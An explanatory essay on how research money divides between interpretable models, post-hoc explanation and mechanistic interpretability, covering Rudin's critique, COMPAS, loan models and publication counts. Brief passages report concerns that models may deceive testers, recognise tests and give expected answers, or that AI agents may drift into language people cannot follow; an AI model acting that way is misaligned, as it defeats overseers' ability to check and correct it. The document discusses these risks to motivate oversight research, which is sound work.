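# Funding and research priorities for transparent versus black-box machine learning

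## What do "transparent", "explainable" and "black-box" mean, and who pays for the research?

Machine learning is a way of making computer programs in which an algorithm works out a rule from examples that people supply. This rule, called a model, takes in facts and returns a prediction. Banks use small models to estimate whether an applicant will repay a loan, and courts use them to estimate whether a prisoner will be arrested again after release. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, are much bigger and produce text by predicting one word after another.

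People can read some machine-learning models line by line, but others are unreadable even to the people who built them. Some researchers argue that the unreadable models get most of the money, talent and teaching, and that this is partly why readable ones remain expensive and awkward to build. People in this dispute often use the same word to mean different things.

### Two kinds of black box

A black box is a model whose workings people cannot follow. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gave two possible reasons: the model is too complicated for anyone to understand, or its owner keeps it secret.

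Claude, a language model sold by the AI company Anthropic, is too complicated to understand fully. It performs billions of computations for every word it produces, using strategies that emerged in training and that no programmer wrote. Anthropic's researchers can inspect any part of Claude, but the company acknowledged in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that they do not understand how such models do most of what they do.

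COMPAS, a risk score widely used in US bail and parole decisions, estimates whether someone will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors, and it is a black box because its formula is a trade secret. Experts designed it by hand from surveys, and Rudin reads its documentation as describing a formula that people could follow if they were allowed to see it. Publishing the formula would therefore probably make COMPAS understandable, but publishing every number inside Claude would not do the same for Claude.

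A model can be a black box because it is both secret and too complex for people to understand, as Claude is for anyone outside Anthropic. An owner who wants to keep a model secret also has some reason to make it more complex, because outsiders could easily reverse-engineer a model with only a few terms.

### One loan application, two kinds of reason

US lenders must tell a rejected applicant the "principal reasons" for the refusal, under a requirement dating from a 1976 change in the law. The reasons must come from factors the lender actually scored, as *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) sets out. How a lender finds those reasons depends on the kind of model it uses.

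An interpretable, or transparent, model is one whose designers constrain its form so that a person can follow how it reaches each prediction. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, built one from about 10,000 applications for home-equity credit. The records came from FICO, the company behind the main US credit score. Each row describes one homeowner by 23 features, such as the average age of their credit accounts, and the model predicts whether that person will fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years. Data like this, in rows and columns with meaningful features, is called tabular data.

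The model adds up points. One feature is a summary risk estimate, on which lower numbers mean higher risk. An applicant with an estimate of 33 falls below four thresholds (64, 71, 76 and 81) and gets 0.782, 0.748, 0.595 and 0.768 points. Everyone whose estimate is on file also gets −1.094, so the total for this feature is 1.799. The threshold points can never be negative, so a worse estimate never lowers the predicted risk.

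The designers sorted the 23 features into ten groups. Within each group the model adds the points and a constant, then converts the sum into a probability of default with the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). It then combines the ten group probabilities r₁ to r₁₀, using weights α₁ to α₁₀ and a constant b, into a final risk:

r = σ(b + α₁r₁ + α₂r₂ + … + α₁₀r₁₀)

The model's estimated risk of default for one demonstration applicant is 95.2%. The two largest contributions come from the groups of entries on missed payments (1.973) and length of credit history (1.947). Anyone can see which entries in those groups are responsible, such as the applicant's accounts being on average no more than 48 months old. The lender can give the applicant these reasons, and the applicant can redo the sum.

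Interpretable models differ in how much effort they take to understand. Ten groups of point tables take some study. *AI Explainability 360* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that an IBM team entered in the same FICO contest, which consists of two rules with three conditions each. That model is sparser. A sparse model has so few rules, terms or features that a person can take in the whole of it.

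Suppose the lender had instead scored the same applicant with a random forest, a model that combines the outputs of many decision trees. Chen and colleagues trained one on the same records for comparison and judged it too complex to draw. The forest would return a risk figure but no point table, so the lender would need a post-hoc explanation, which is an account of a black box's behaviour produced by a separate method after training. The explanation might give the feature that mattered most according to an approximation of the model, or the change that would have reversed the decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists both, along with a sentence written by a loan officer afterwards.

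The most popular post-hoc method for tabular data is SHAP. It measures how much each feature moved a single prediction, averaging the feature's effect over all possible combinations of features. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) applied SHAP to a random forest trained on German loan records from the 1970s. The model put one applicant's risk at 70%, above the researchers' 25% threshold for refusal. According to SHAP, the length of the loan affected the prediction most. It was 48 months, compared with an average of about 18 among approved applicants.

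SHAP outputs numbers such as +0.135, which mean nothing to most borrowers, so the researchers had language models turn the top three features into a letter. The borrower therefore receives a language model's description of SHAP's estimate of what the forest did. Some letters contained plausible but false statements.

Post-hoc reasons can conflict even when no language model is involved. Chen and colleagues give the example of a credit-score notice that lists a customer's low credit use as a strength and having fewer than five open accounts as a sign of risk. The customer can't tell from the notice whether to open more accounts, but someone who could see the formula would know.

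Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2019), in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, draw a separate distinction between local explanations, which cover a single prediction, and global ones, which describe the behaviour of the whole model. The SHAP figures for the German applicant are local. The point tables are global, but they also show the reasons for any single prediction.

### One answer from a language model

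A language model has no column for income or missed payments. Its input is text, and a list of the most influential words would leave open what the model did with them. Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to work out what the internal parts of a trained neural network compute. (A neural network is a model made of layers of simple units, whose connections training adjusts; language models are very large ones.)

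In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave a small commercial version of Claude the start of a sentence, "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model completed it with "Austin". It might have memorised the link between Dallas and Austin, or it might have first identified the state as Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas.

Looking at single units is not enough, because one unit typically responds to many unrelated things. The researchers instead trained a substitute model that approximately reproduces the network's internal activity using 30 million "features". Only a few features are active at once, and many correspond to something a person can name, such as Texas. Sparse autoencoders, the better-known tool of this kind, also split a network's internal activity into many features with few active at once. The researchers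 then traced which features influenced which others. One path led from "Dallas" to "Texas", and then from "Texas" and "capital" together to "Austin". In parallel, another path led directly from "Dallas" to "Austin".

That finding was about the stand-in, so the team then tested Claude itself. Suppressing the Dallas features made the model output other state capitals. Replacing the Texas features with California ones, taken from a similar sentence about Oakland, made it output "Sacramento". This is good evidence that Claude did use the Texas step.

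It still explains much less than the loan applicant's point tables, which account for all of the 95.2%. Lindsey and colleagues reported satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those successes captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Anthropic said that, at the time, a person needed a few hours to understand the trace for a prompt of a few dozen words.

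### Where the categories blur

Explainable AI (XAI) is the research field that makes model behaviour understandable, mostly through post-hoc explanation. "Explainable" therefore tends to describe a black box with an explanation attached, while "interpretable" describes a model that needs none. However, the IBM paper *AI Explainability 360* uses the two words more or less interchangeably, as it states in a footnote.

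Mechanistic interpretability is harder to classify. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, treat it as a separate field, though they warn that the categories overlap. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) places it midway between interpretable models and post-hoc explanation. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, classifies sparse autoencoders as post-hoc methods because they only approximate a network's activity. Interpretable models are not always small, and *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) concerns language models whose training builds in the explanation from the start.

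"Transparency research" is a convenient umbrella term for work on interpretable models, post-hoc explanation and mechanistic interpretability. Anyone estimating how its budget is divided has to decide first how to classify the mechanistic work, and that choice can change the estimate.

### Who pays, and for what

Public agencies spend tax money and usually want published findings, trained researchers and progress on a mission such as health or defence. Philanthropies give money to advance a cause, without expecting a profit. Both often fund academic work on transparency. Rudin thanks the US National Science Foundation, the National Institutes of Health, DARPA (the Pentagon's research agency) and two private foundations. *One Explanation Does Not Fit XIL* (2023), a paper on explanation methods, credits a German state ministry, the European Union's research programme and the Volkswagen Foundation.

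Researchers can accept a funder's money without sharing its outlook. Rudin reprints a chart from DARPA's call for proposals on explainable AI to criticize it, and thanks DARPA as one of her funders in the same paper.

AI companies want better products, customers who trust them, and some assurance about what they are selling. IBM released its AI Explainability 360 software for free under a licence that allows commercial use. Arya and colleagues report that IBM also sells a library built on it, with proprietary algorithms and support added. An Anthropic article describes interpretability as a high-risk, high-reward investment that could let the company check whether a model's aims match human values. The article ends by inviting readers to apply for jobs on the team, so recruitment is presumably part of the return. IBM's article on that work, *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black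 box*, says both firms want models that people can understand, trust and improve.

Investors, such as venture capital funds and shareholders, want their stakes to grow. Their money reaches research mostly through the companies they own, so they care about what those companies can charge for. It is hard to charge per prediction for a model simple enough to print on a card. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018), an earlier paper by the team behind the loan model, raises the possibility that FICO might benefit more from a "secret sauce" even when a readable model is available. Investors do sometimes back transparency itself, and one interpretability startup raised $50 million in 2025.

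### Three complaints about the balance

People who say that the money goes to the wrong place may be making any of three claims.

- Claim (a): too much goes to building opaque models where interpretable ones would do.
- Claim (b): within transparency research, too much goes to explaining black boxes and too little to building interpretable models.
- Claim (c): too much goes to making frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, more capable, and too little to understanding them.

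Rudin makes the first two claims. Claim (a) is mainly about small predictive models for decisions such as lending and parole. It depends on whether a model must lose accuracy to become understandable, the supposed accuracy-interpretability trade-off. If interpretable models were much less accurate, it might be sensible for a bank to pay for a black box.

Claim (b) is about how researchers divide a smaller pool of funding. Van den Bulck and colleagues say that post-hoc methods dominate the XAI literature on tabular data, and *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* says much the same of research on neural networks. This shows that post-hoc methods get more of the research, but not that they get too much, since many black boxes are already in use and somebody has to examine them.

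Claim (c) compares the cost of building the largest models with the cost of studying them. Someone can accept it without objecting to a bank's random forest. The remedies for claims (b) and (c) can also conflict. A large new grant for tracing features inside Claude would reduce the imbalance in claim (c), but it would worsen the imbalance in claim (b) if that work counts as explaining a black box.

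## Why do critics say research money goes to the wrong methods?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, makes claims (a) and (b) in a single argument. Her argument is about what researchers try to build and who can earn money from it, and it includes no budget figures. Applying it to funding is therefore an inference, but a small one, since research grants largely pay for researchers' time.

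### Rudin's argument

The argument has five premises.

1. Most researchers believe that an interpretable model must be less accurate, so many never try to build one. For tabular data, the belief is usually false.
2. Researchers learn deep learning, which is the building of neural networks with many layers, and do not learn interpretable methods.
3. Machine-learning toolkits offer few useful interfaces for interpretable methods.
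4. Interpretable models take more work to build. A constraint such as "use as few terms as possible" makes the computation harder, and somebody who knows the subject has to choose the constraints.
5. Companies can profit from a secret model, but not easily from one that anybody can read.

If these premises are all true, people build too few interpretable models, and the scarcity of such models is not evidence that they work badly. This argument depends heavily on the second sentence of premise 1, because the other premises explain a shortage, but a shortage of inferior models would do little harm.

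Later sections test premise 1 against accuracy comparisons, premise 4 against the history of computing costs, and premise 5 against the record of what companies fund. Training and toolkits (premises 2 and 3) come up in the sections on how funding makes methods practical and on what would make tools easier to use. The next section tests the conclusion against spending and publication figures.

Rudin came to this view partly through a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. The data were messy and included free-text repair tickets, records from a new manhole inspection programme and cable accounts going back to the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. The team gained much more by reading its models to find and fix errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from. The most accurate models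 it found were sparse. This is one participant's account of one project, but the mechanism is plausible because people can only fix mistakes they notice.

Rudin also gives a theoretical reason to expect accurate interpretable models. A limited dataset often can't single out one best model, and many different models predict almost equally well. All such models of a given type form the Rashomon set. If this set is large and varied, it probably includes a simple model. Rudin offers this as a hypothesis, and even if a simple model exists, it may be hard to find.

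Rudin blames publishing habits for the survival of what she sees as a false belief in the trade-off. Reviewers often reject papers that report little or no improvement over existing algorithms, so authors have a reason to pick datasets that suit their method and to tune competing methods badly. The belief also survives partly because researchers who never attempt an interpretable model won't find out that it would have worked.

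The case for claim (b) is more abstract. Rudin argues that a post-hoc explanation cannot match the black box perfectly, because if it did, it would be an interpretable model and nobody would need the black box. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, and the user may not know which ones. This is a good reason not to rely on explanations in parole decisions, but a weaker reason not to fund them, because imperfect explanations can still help people find faults. Rudin describes a neural network for reading X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable", which appears on images from one type of machine and does not describe the patient's health. She adds that an interpretable model "or even an explainable model" would have exposed the problem.

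Critics were still making this complaint in 2025, when Garouani, Mothe and colleagues wrote in *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* that researchers still concentrate on explaining black boxes. They favour building rules from human experts into a neural network during training, but found that most software for this was a proof of concept or hard to obtain, which fits premise 3. However, they also report that popular post-hoc tools such as SHAP work poorly with large datasets, so both approaches have software problems.

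### A licensed score and three free rules

COMPAS, the secret risk score described earlier, is Rudin's main example of the profit in secrecy. It comes inside software that the US justice system pays to license, and its 130-plus factors may include a person's social and economic circumstances. Rudin compares it with a model that an algorithm called CORELS produced from records in Broward County, Florida. This is the entire model:

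- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The rules predict an arrest for a 22-year-old with two prior offences, who meets the second rule, but not for a 40-year-old with three, who meets none of them. The rules are free, and on the Broward County data their rates of false alarms and missed arrests were similar to those of COMPAS.

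The two models have similar error rates, but both may be poor. The rules also give a court only a yes or a no, which is less information than a graded score provides. But the evidence extends beyond one county, since Rudin cites two other studies in which interpretable and standard methods predicted reoffending about equally well across many types of crime and definitions of reoffending.

Simplicity also has practical benefits. COMPAS relies on people typing in survey answers, and mistakes in those answers have sometimes affected bail decisions. If people get 1% of entries wrong, as Rudin assumes, about 73% of 130-entry forms would contain at least one mistake, compared with about 3% of three-entry forms. COMPAS also ignores how serious the current crime is. Judges are supposed to allow for that themselves, but Rudin suspects that many don't know this. The three rules also leave out the current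 crime, but anyone who reads them can see that.

The secrecy has also made it hard to settle whether COMPAS is biased. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica built a simple model that approximated COMPAS, with race as one of its inputs, and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race. Rudin replies that this doesn't follow. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so an approximation can use race even if the original does not. With the three rules, anyone can check that race is not an input. (The predictions could still fall more heavily on one group, because of the same correlations.)

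Nobody could make a living by selling those rules, because the first court to buy them could print them on a card for every other court to copy. But a company with a secret formula can charge a licence fee every year. The makers of a readable model would need payment before they released it, and one of Rudin's policy proposals is a lump sum of this kind.

A company could still sell services around a free model, such as training or technical support, as IBM does with its free explanation software. But without such a business, there is probably no sales team to bid for a court's contract or add the model to the court's computer system. This may partly explain why, as Rudin reports, the evidence had not slowed the justice system's move towards proprietary models.

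Rudin's deeper worry is that mistakes can harm people without hurting the companies behind the models. A prisoner may spend extra years in jail because of a typing error, while the company that designed the complicated form loses nothing. She also cites the California wildfires of 2018, when Google showed air quality readings from the company BreezoMeter. Its proprietary model rated the air as ideal for outdoor activities while people were finding ash on their cars. The US Environmental Protection Agency had a free, well-tested index. The episode shows that a large buyer can choose a secret product when a good public one exists, but it can't show that a transparent model would have avoided the error, because nobody outside BreezoMeter knows what went wrong.

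Companies sometimes defend secrecy by saying that people would game a published formula. Rudin answers that a well-designed score should reward only real improvements, so that people who raise their credit score also become more creditworthy. The defence is even weaker for the three rules, because nobody can change their age or erase a prior offence to get a better result.

COMPAS supports only part of Rudin's argument, though. Experts wrote its formula by hand, so its success didn't result from researchers learning only deep learning or from the difficulty of computing sparse models.

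### A contest that asked for a black box

An example of premise 1 is the Explainable Machine Learning Challenge, which FICO held in 2018 using the home-equity loan records described earlier. The organisers told entrants to build a black-box model that predicted default and then explain it.

Rudin and her colleagues submitted an interpretable model instead, the one that adds up points in ten groups. Rudin reports that interpretable models did as well on these data as black boxes with explanations. The team won the contest's FICO Recognition Prize. Rudin says the organisers and judges hadn't asked for an interpretable model because they hadn't expected anyone could build one.

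The contest is Rudin's most direct evidence about funding, because a contest is a small funding scheme that offers a prize and publicity for one kind of work. Entrants who followed the instructions put effort into explaining a black box that the task did not require. If every entrant had done so, the organizers would not have learned that the black box was unnecessary. A government agency's call for proposals can have the same effect with far more money, and Rudin criticizes DARPA's call on explainable AI for assuming a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

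One reason for caution is that the account comes from one of the winning model's designers. Another is that the data were tabular, and interpretable models should do best on tabular data. A contest on X-ray images would have been a harder test.

### The argument for frontier models

No one has a table of points that can write a computer program or answer questions about history. Claim (c) therefore needs a different argument. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made one based on timing in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025).

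Amodei wrote in April 2025 that AI equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. He was also willing to bet that within five to ten years researchers would have something like an MRI scan for models, able to find a wide range of problems. On those dates, the powerful models would arrive at least three years before the scan. Amodei calls this a race between interpretability and model intelligence, and says interpretability gets less attention than new model releases, although it is arguably more important.

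Looking inside models is harder than testing their behaviour, but Amodei thinks it is worth spending money on because behaviour is unreliable evidence of deception. A model that has learned to deceive may also deceive its testers, and he compares questioning it to asking suspected terrorists whether they are terrorists. Testers also can't currently discover "jailbreaks", which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards, without trying them.

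Anthropic's researchers had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more. That would put the share found at around 3% or less. In a separate exercise, one team planted a fault in a model and several other teams found it. Some of the successful teams made good use of interpretability tools, which shows that the tools can help but not that they were necessary.

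Amodei wanted other companies, naming Google DeepMind and OpenAI, to put more resources into interpretability. Anthropic was increasing its own effort and investing in interpretability startups, aiming to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. He also appealed to academics to join, since much of the research needs little computing power, and complained of reports that a major conference had rejected a popular workshop on the subject for flimsy reasons. He asked governments to make companies disclose their safety practices, but not to require interpretability scans, because nobody yet knew what such a law should demand. He argued that limiting chip exports to China could give democracies a lead of a year or two, and that they could use part of that time to work on interpretability.

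Amodei's essay does not give figures for how much any company spends on interpretability or on making models more capable. He has unusual control over that balance because he runs a company that both builds and studies frontier models. He believes people can steer the technology's progress but not stop it. A reader who disagrees could accept everything he says about the danger and still conclude that companies should slow down, whatever they spend on interpretability.

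In June 2026, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West, a researcher at the Swiss university EPFL, warned in a *Science* editorial that the time for understanding AI may be running out. TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI* describes two of their concerns. One is "operational opacity", which arises as AI systems increasingly design and refine other AI systems, so that people can see the results but find it harder to explain what produced them. The other is "interactional opacity", which could arise if AI agents communicate mainly with each other and drift away from language people can follow.

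If Horvitz and West are right, understanding AI will become more expensive the longer researchers wait. They think partial insight can catch some risks early, so they do not ask for complete understanding. They write that without sustained effort, people may depend on "systems that we can neither adequately understand nor effectively guide" (quoted in Pettersen, 2026, *When the Creation Becomes Opaque*).

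One remedy Horvitz and West propose is that AI systems that help to develop AI should produce explanations people can inspect. This runs into the problem Amodei raised about questioning a suspect. Horvitz and West seem aware of the difficulty, because they also warn that models may recognise a test and give the answers evaluators expect. They want tests that are closer to real use. They also fear that people will "gradually lose interest in understanding and guiding AI", which would presumably make the research harder to fund.

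### Replace the black box or study it?

Rudin wants people to replace black boxes wherever they can, while Amodei accepts them and wants better tools for studying them. Amodei notes that the law keeps opaque models out of some mortgage decisions because lenders must be able to explain those decisions, and he presents this as a problem that better interpretability could solve. On Rudin's view, lenders should use an interpretable model, and work on making an opaque one meet the legal requirement is wasted unless the opaque model predicts better.

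The two are also meant for different audiences. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes explanations for ordinary people from explanations for theorists, which are often highly technical. A defendant or a judge should be able to use Rudin's three rules. Amodei's scan would be for specialists, and the public would have to trust the specialists' reports.

Amodei hopes to make interpretability a commercial advantage for Anthropic, especially in industries that will pay for explanations of decisions. A company could then sell explanations while keeping its model secret, so it would have a reason to fund transparency research but not to publish a model that anyone can read.

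The gap between transparent and black-box models is narrower for neural networks that classify images. Rudin's group built a network that identifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph, such as the head or throat, with typical examples from its training images. The network calculates its answer from these comparisons, so it needs no separate explanation. It was about as accurate as the black box from which the group had derived it, but harder to train, because nobody had yet developed the techniques that make ordinary networks easy to train. Rudin complains about this kind of neglect. Bryon Aragam, quoted in Chicago Booth's *Can We Break Open AI's Black Box*, goes further, saying that designers can build interpretability into even the biggest networks from the start. If so, Rudin's argument would also apply to frontier models.

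Other critics think that mechanistic interpretability already gets too much money. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* sums up the field's record as "High Investment, No Returns". It argues that a model needs much of its complexity to handle unusual cases that no simple rule covers. An explanation short enough for a person to grasp will leave out those cases, which are often the dangerous ones. This objection is serious for a tool meant to guarantee safety, but less so for one that only has to catch some faults.

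Some later work is encouraging for Amodei's side. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the startup Goodfire, argues that networks look opaque largely because researchers have had bad tools and too little imagination. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model, in 2023. Using modern AI tools, he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. The two figures may not measure quite the same thing. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubts that this approach can guarantee a complete picture, since a neuron with a harmless main meaning might do something else in combination with others.

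### Is "interpretable" too vague to fund?

Rudin and Amodei both assume that people can agree on what it means to understand a model. Lipton (2016) disputes this in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*. He argues that papers give different and sometimes conflicting reasons for wanting interpretability, and that many call a model interpretable without defining the word. He also questions the common view that simple linear models, which multiply each input by a weight and add up the results, are interpretable and deep neural networks are not.

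Lipton (2017) develops the point in *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!*, saying that a linear model is interpretable if the word means "simple". If it means being able to give reasons in words, the answer is "maybe", with help from a post-hoc method. If it means showing how the world works, the answer is no. For a human decision-maker, the answers are nearly the opposite. The three rules for predicting arrests are interpretable in the first sense, because anyone can follow them, but not in the third, because they don't explain why young men get arrested.

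Critics say money can go to the wrong methods whether the research is on transparent or black-box models. Lipton complains that researchers have "a surfeit of hammers, and no agreed-upon nails". Researchers say that doctors demand interpretable models, but few have asked doctors what they want. Careers depend on technical work, and machine-learning conferences will publish a supposedly interpretable algorithm more readily than a paper about whether such claims make sense. Lipton is not against the field. He rejects the argument that machines' decisions needn't be explained because people can't explain theirs either, and he points out that people who say this still ask others for their reasons.

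*On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) traces the complaint about poor definitions to 1994, when the researcher Yves Kodratoff called for objective definitions of comprehensibility. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Discovery* (2023) found still no consensus on definitions, and that vague ones had probably kept researchers from agreeing on how to check whether their methods work.

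Rudin replies that no single definition can serve every purpose, and that the field doesn't need one. Accuracy also has different measures for different tasks, and people still consider it meaningful. She and her colleagues define an interpretable model as one that obeys "a domain-specific set of constraints that make reasoning processes understandable" (quoted in *Reinforcement Learning in Practice*, 2022). One such constraint guarantees that a worse estimate never lowers the loan model's predicted risk. In their survey, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), they attribute much of the confusion to the label "XAI", which lumps together explaining a black box and designing an interpretable model.

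The reply works well for a single application, where a designer can write the constraints down and anyone can check that the model obeys them. But the definition still contains the word "understandable", and only a trial with real users can show whether a loan officer understands a model, whereas accuracy can be calculated from data. Lipton's objection is therefore stronger against claims about the whole field. A court can compare COMPAS with three printed rules without a general definition, but calculating the share of research money that goes to interpretable models requires first deciding which models count as interpretable.

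## What do spending and publication figures show?

No published total seems to exist for what the world spends on interpretable models, post-hoc explanation or mechanistic interpretability. People usually measure the balance by counting papers instead, since conferences and journals list everything they accept. Paper counts reflect spending only roughly, because two students with a laptop can produce a paper, as can a company team with thousands of chips, while research that a company keeps private produces none. Still, they are the best available evidence on claims (b) and (c).

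### Safety and interpretability papers

The most detailed count for claim (c) covers ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine learning conferences. A dataset released in 2026 includes all 55,794 papers they accepted from 2019 up to ICML 2026. The language model DeepSeek V4 Flash sorted each paper into one of four classes based on its title and abstract. The classes were AI safety (research on the dangers of frontier models and on models that pursue aims their makers did not intend), ethics and fairness, general capabilities, and a mixed class for truthfulness, reliability and explainable AI.

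| Conference year | Safety as a share of all papers | Number on safety | Number of all papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

Interpretability was the largest of the 17 safety topics, with 657 papers over the whole period. These made up 28% of the safety papers but only about 1.2% of all papers the conferences accepted.

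The 1.2% is too low for transparency research as a whole, because papers on explainable AI went into a different class. A paper that uses sparse autoencoders to look for deception would probably count as safety, while one that improves SHAP would not. An audit by Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found 617 papers on explaining or interpreting models at six meetings of the same three conferences between 2023 and 2025. The dataset has only 471 safety papers of every kind for 2023 and 2024. If the six meetings accepted about as many papers as the conferences did in 2023 and 2024 (15,524), transparency research made up roughly 4% of the total.

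The dataset also leaves out workshop papers, preprints and blog posts, where much safety research appears. Part of the rise since 2019 reflects the growing number of large language models. Few existed in 2019, so few people were writing about their dangers.

Specialist safety money doesn't seem to explain most of the growth. In the dataset, 954 safety papers for 2026 had retrievable full text, and only 150 of those had an identified link to a known safety organisation or funder. The search probably missed some links, but most of these papers apparently came from researchers on ordinary salaries and grants.

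The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, counts papers at six conferences that use terms linked to "responsible AI", which includes privacy, fairness, transparency and security. At the four general conferences among the six, these papers made up about 8% of the total in 2025, a share that has been flat since 2019. Papers on transparency and explainability numbered 393 in 2023, 355 in 2024 and 405 in 2025. The number of papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS rose by 85% from 2023 to 2025, so by this measure transparency research grew more slowly than the field.

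Both counts can be right because research on the safety of frontier models grew very fast from almost nothing, while older topics such as explanation grew more slowly than the field as a whole. A keyword search can also miss recent work that uses newer terms.

### Safety's share of all AI research

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University counts articles well beyond the big conferences. Its latest figures cover English-language research from 2019 to 2024. US authors contributed to 11,829 articles on AI safety, or 21% of the world total, which implies about 56,000 worldwide. Chinese authors contributed to 459,932 articles on AI of every kind, or 25% of the world total, which implies about 1.8 million worldwide. Safety therefore made up about 3% of AI research overall, about 4.5% of AI articles with US authors and about 1.5% of those with Chinese authors.

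For comparison, medical uses of AI account for about 10%, according to ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*.

ETO identified safety articles with a model trained on a very broad definition of safety that includes security and related concerns. The model sometimes mislabels other articles as safety research. The count also omits research published only in Chinese and research that companies never release, and it doesn't include a separate figure for interpretability.

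An earlier edition, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, put safety at about 2% of AI research for 2018 to 2023. The increase to 3% may be partly real, because safety articles have grown faster than AI research overall in both the United States and China. But ETO also changed its database between the two editions, and the US share of safety articles fell from 30% to 21%, a large drop when the six-year window moved by only one year. The 2% and 3% figures may therefore not be comparable.

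Safety makes up between 3% and 8% of research in these counts, depending on the definition and the years, and the part that looks inside frontier models must be smaller. This is consistent with claim (c) but does not measure it, because most of the 1.8 million articles neither study frontier models nor make them more capable. Much of the work on capability is also never published. Stanford HAI reports that AI companies' average score on an index of openness fell from 58 to 40 in 2025, with large gaps in what they disclose about training data and computing. Paper counts therefore probably overstate the amount of safety work relative to capability work.

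*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) counts the companies' own publications, including 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind. A language model classified each item as safety-related or not based on its title. The safety share was rising at OpenAI and falling at Anthropic, the opposite of what their reputations suggest. However, a product announcement and a year-long research project each count as one item, so Anthropic may have kept up its safety research and started writing more about its products.

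### Explaining black boxes or building interpretable models

For claim (b), the most striking figures come from keyword searches. In Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, a search of Web of Science, a large database of academic publications, gave these results for 2024:

| Search phrase | Publications in 2024 |
|---|---|
| "explainable artificial intelligence" | 1,963 |
| "interpretable artificial intelligence" | 64 |
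| "mechanistic interpretability" | 23 |

By these numbers, there are about 31 papers on explainable AI for every one on interpretable AI. But researchers who build interpretable models more often call their subject "interpretable machine learning", and a search for that phrase returned 960 publications for the same year, which lowers the ratio to about 2 to 1. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka found that adding "explainable machine learning" to the explainable AI search made little difference.

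Even the 2 to 1 ratio only compares how many papers use each phrase. Some authors use the two words interchangeably, so a search for either phrase will also return some papers of the other kind.

The figure of 23 for mechanistic interpretability is also much too low. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka describe two errors that affect such searches. "Exclusion" happens when a relevant paper doesn't use the phrase, perhaps because its authors have never heard of it. Much of this field's work appears on blogs and forums, which the database doesn't list. "Broadness" is the opposite error, in which a search picks up irrelevant papers. Biologists and engineers also write about mechanisms, and one paper found in a medical database was about modelling a brain tumour.

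Keyword searches can miss many papers on a topic. For *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature*, Jacovi (2023) searched for 20 terms, including "saliency" and "feature importance", and kept the 3,101 papers that matched at least two. Jacovi then added papers from other researchers' lists and by following citations, which brought the total to 5,199. The keyword search had found only about 60% of the final collection, and a search for one phrase would presumably find far less.

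Moshkovitz and colleagues avoided part of this problem by asking about each paper's content. They first searched conference abstracts for four words, such as "interpretability". They then used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to remove papers that were not mainly about explaining or interpreting models, and to answer 20 true-or-false questions about each of the remaining 617. To check Gemini's answers, the researchers answered 25 randomly chosen questions themselves, and 22 of their answers (88%) matched. With such a small sample, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 70% to 96%.

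The most common topic, at 31% of papers, was explanation through concepts that people can name, including work on sparse autoencoders. Mechanistic interpretability made up 19%, and methods such as SHAP, which score the importance of each input, made up 18%. About 2% of papers tried to trace a model's behaviour to particular training examples. A paper could count under more than one topic. Mechanistic interpretability's share rose from one year to the next at all three conferences, for example from 20% to 30% at ICLR.

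On claim (b), the audit's result is nearly the opposite of the keyword counts. About 50% of the papers were presented as mainly about models that are interpretable by construction, and about 25% as mainly about post-hoc explanations of black boxes. Rudin herself co-wrote the audit.

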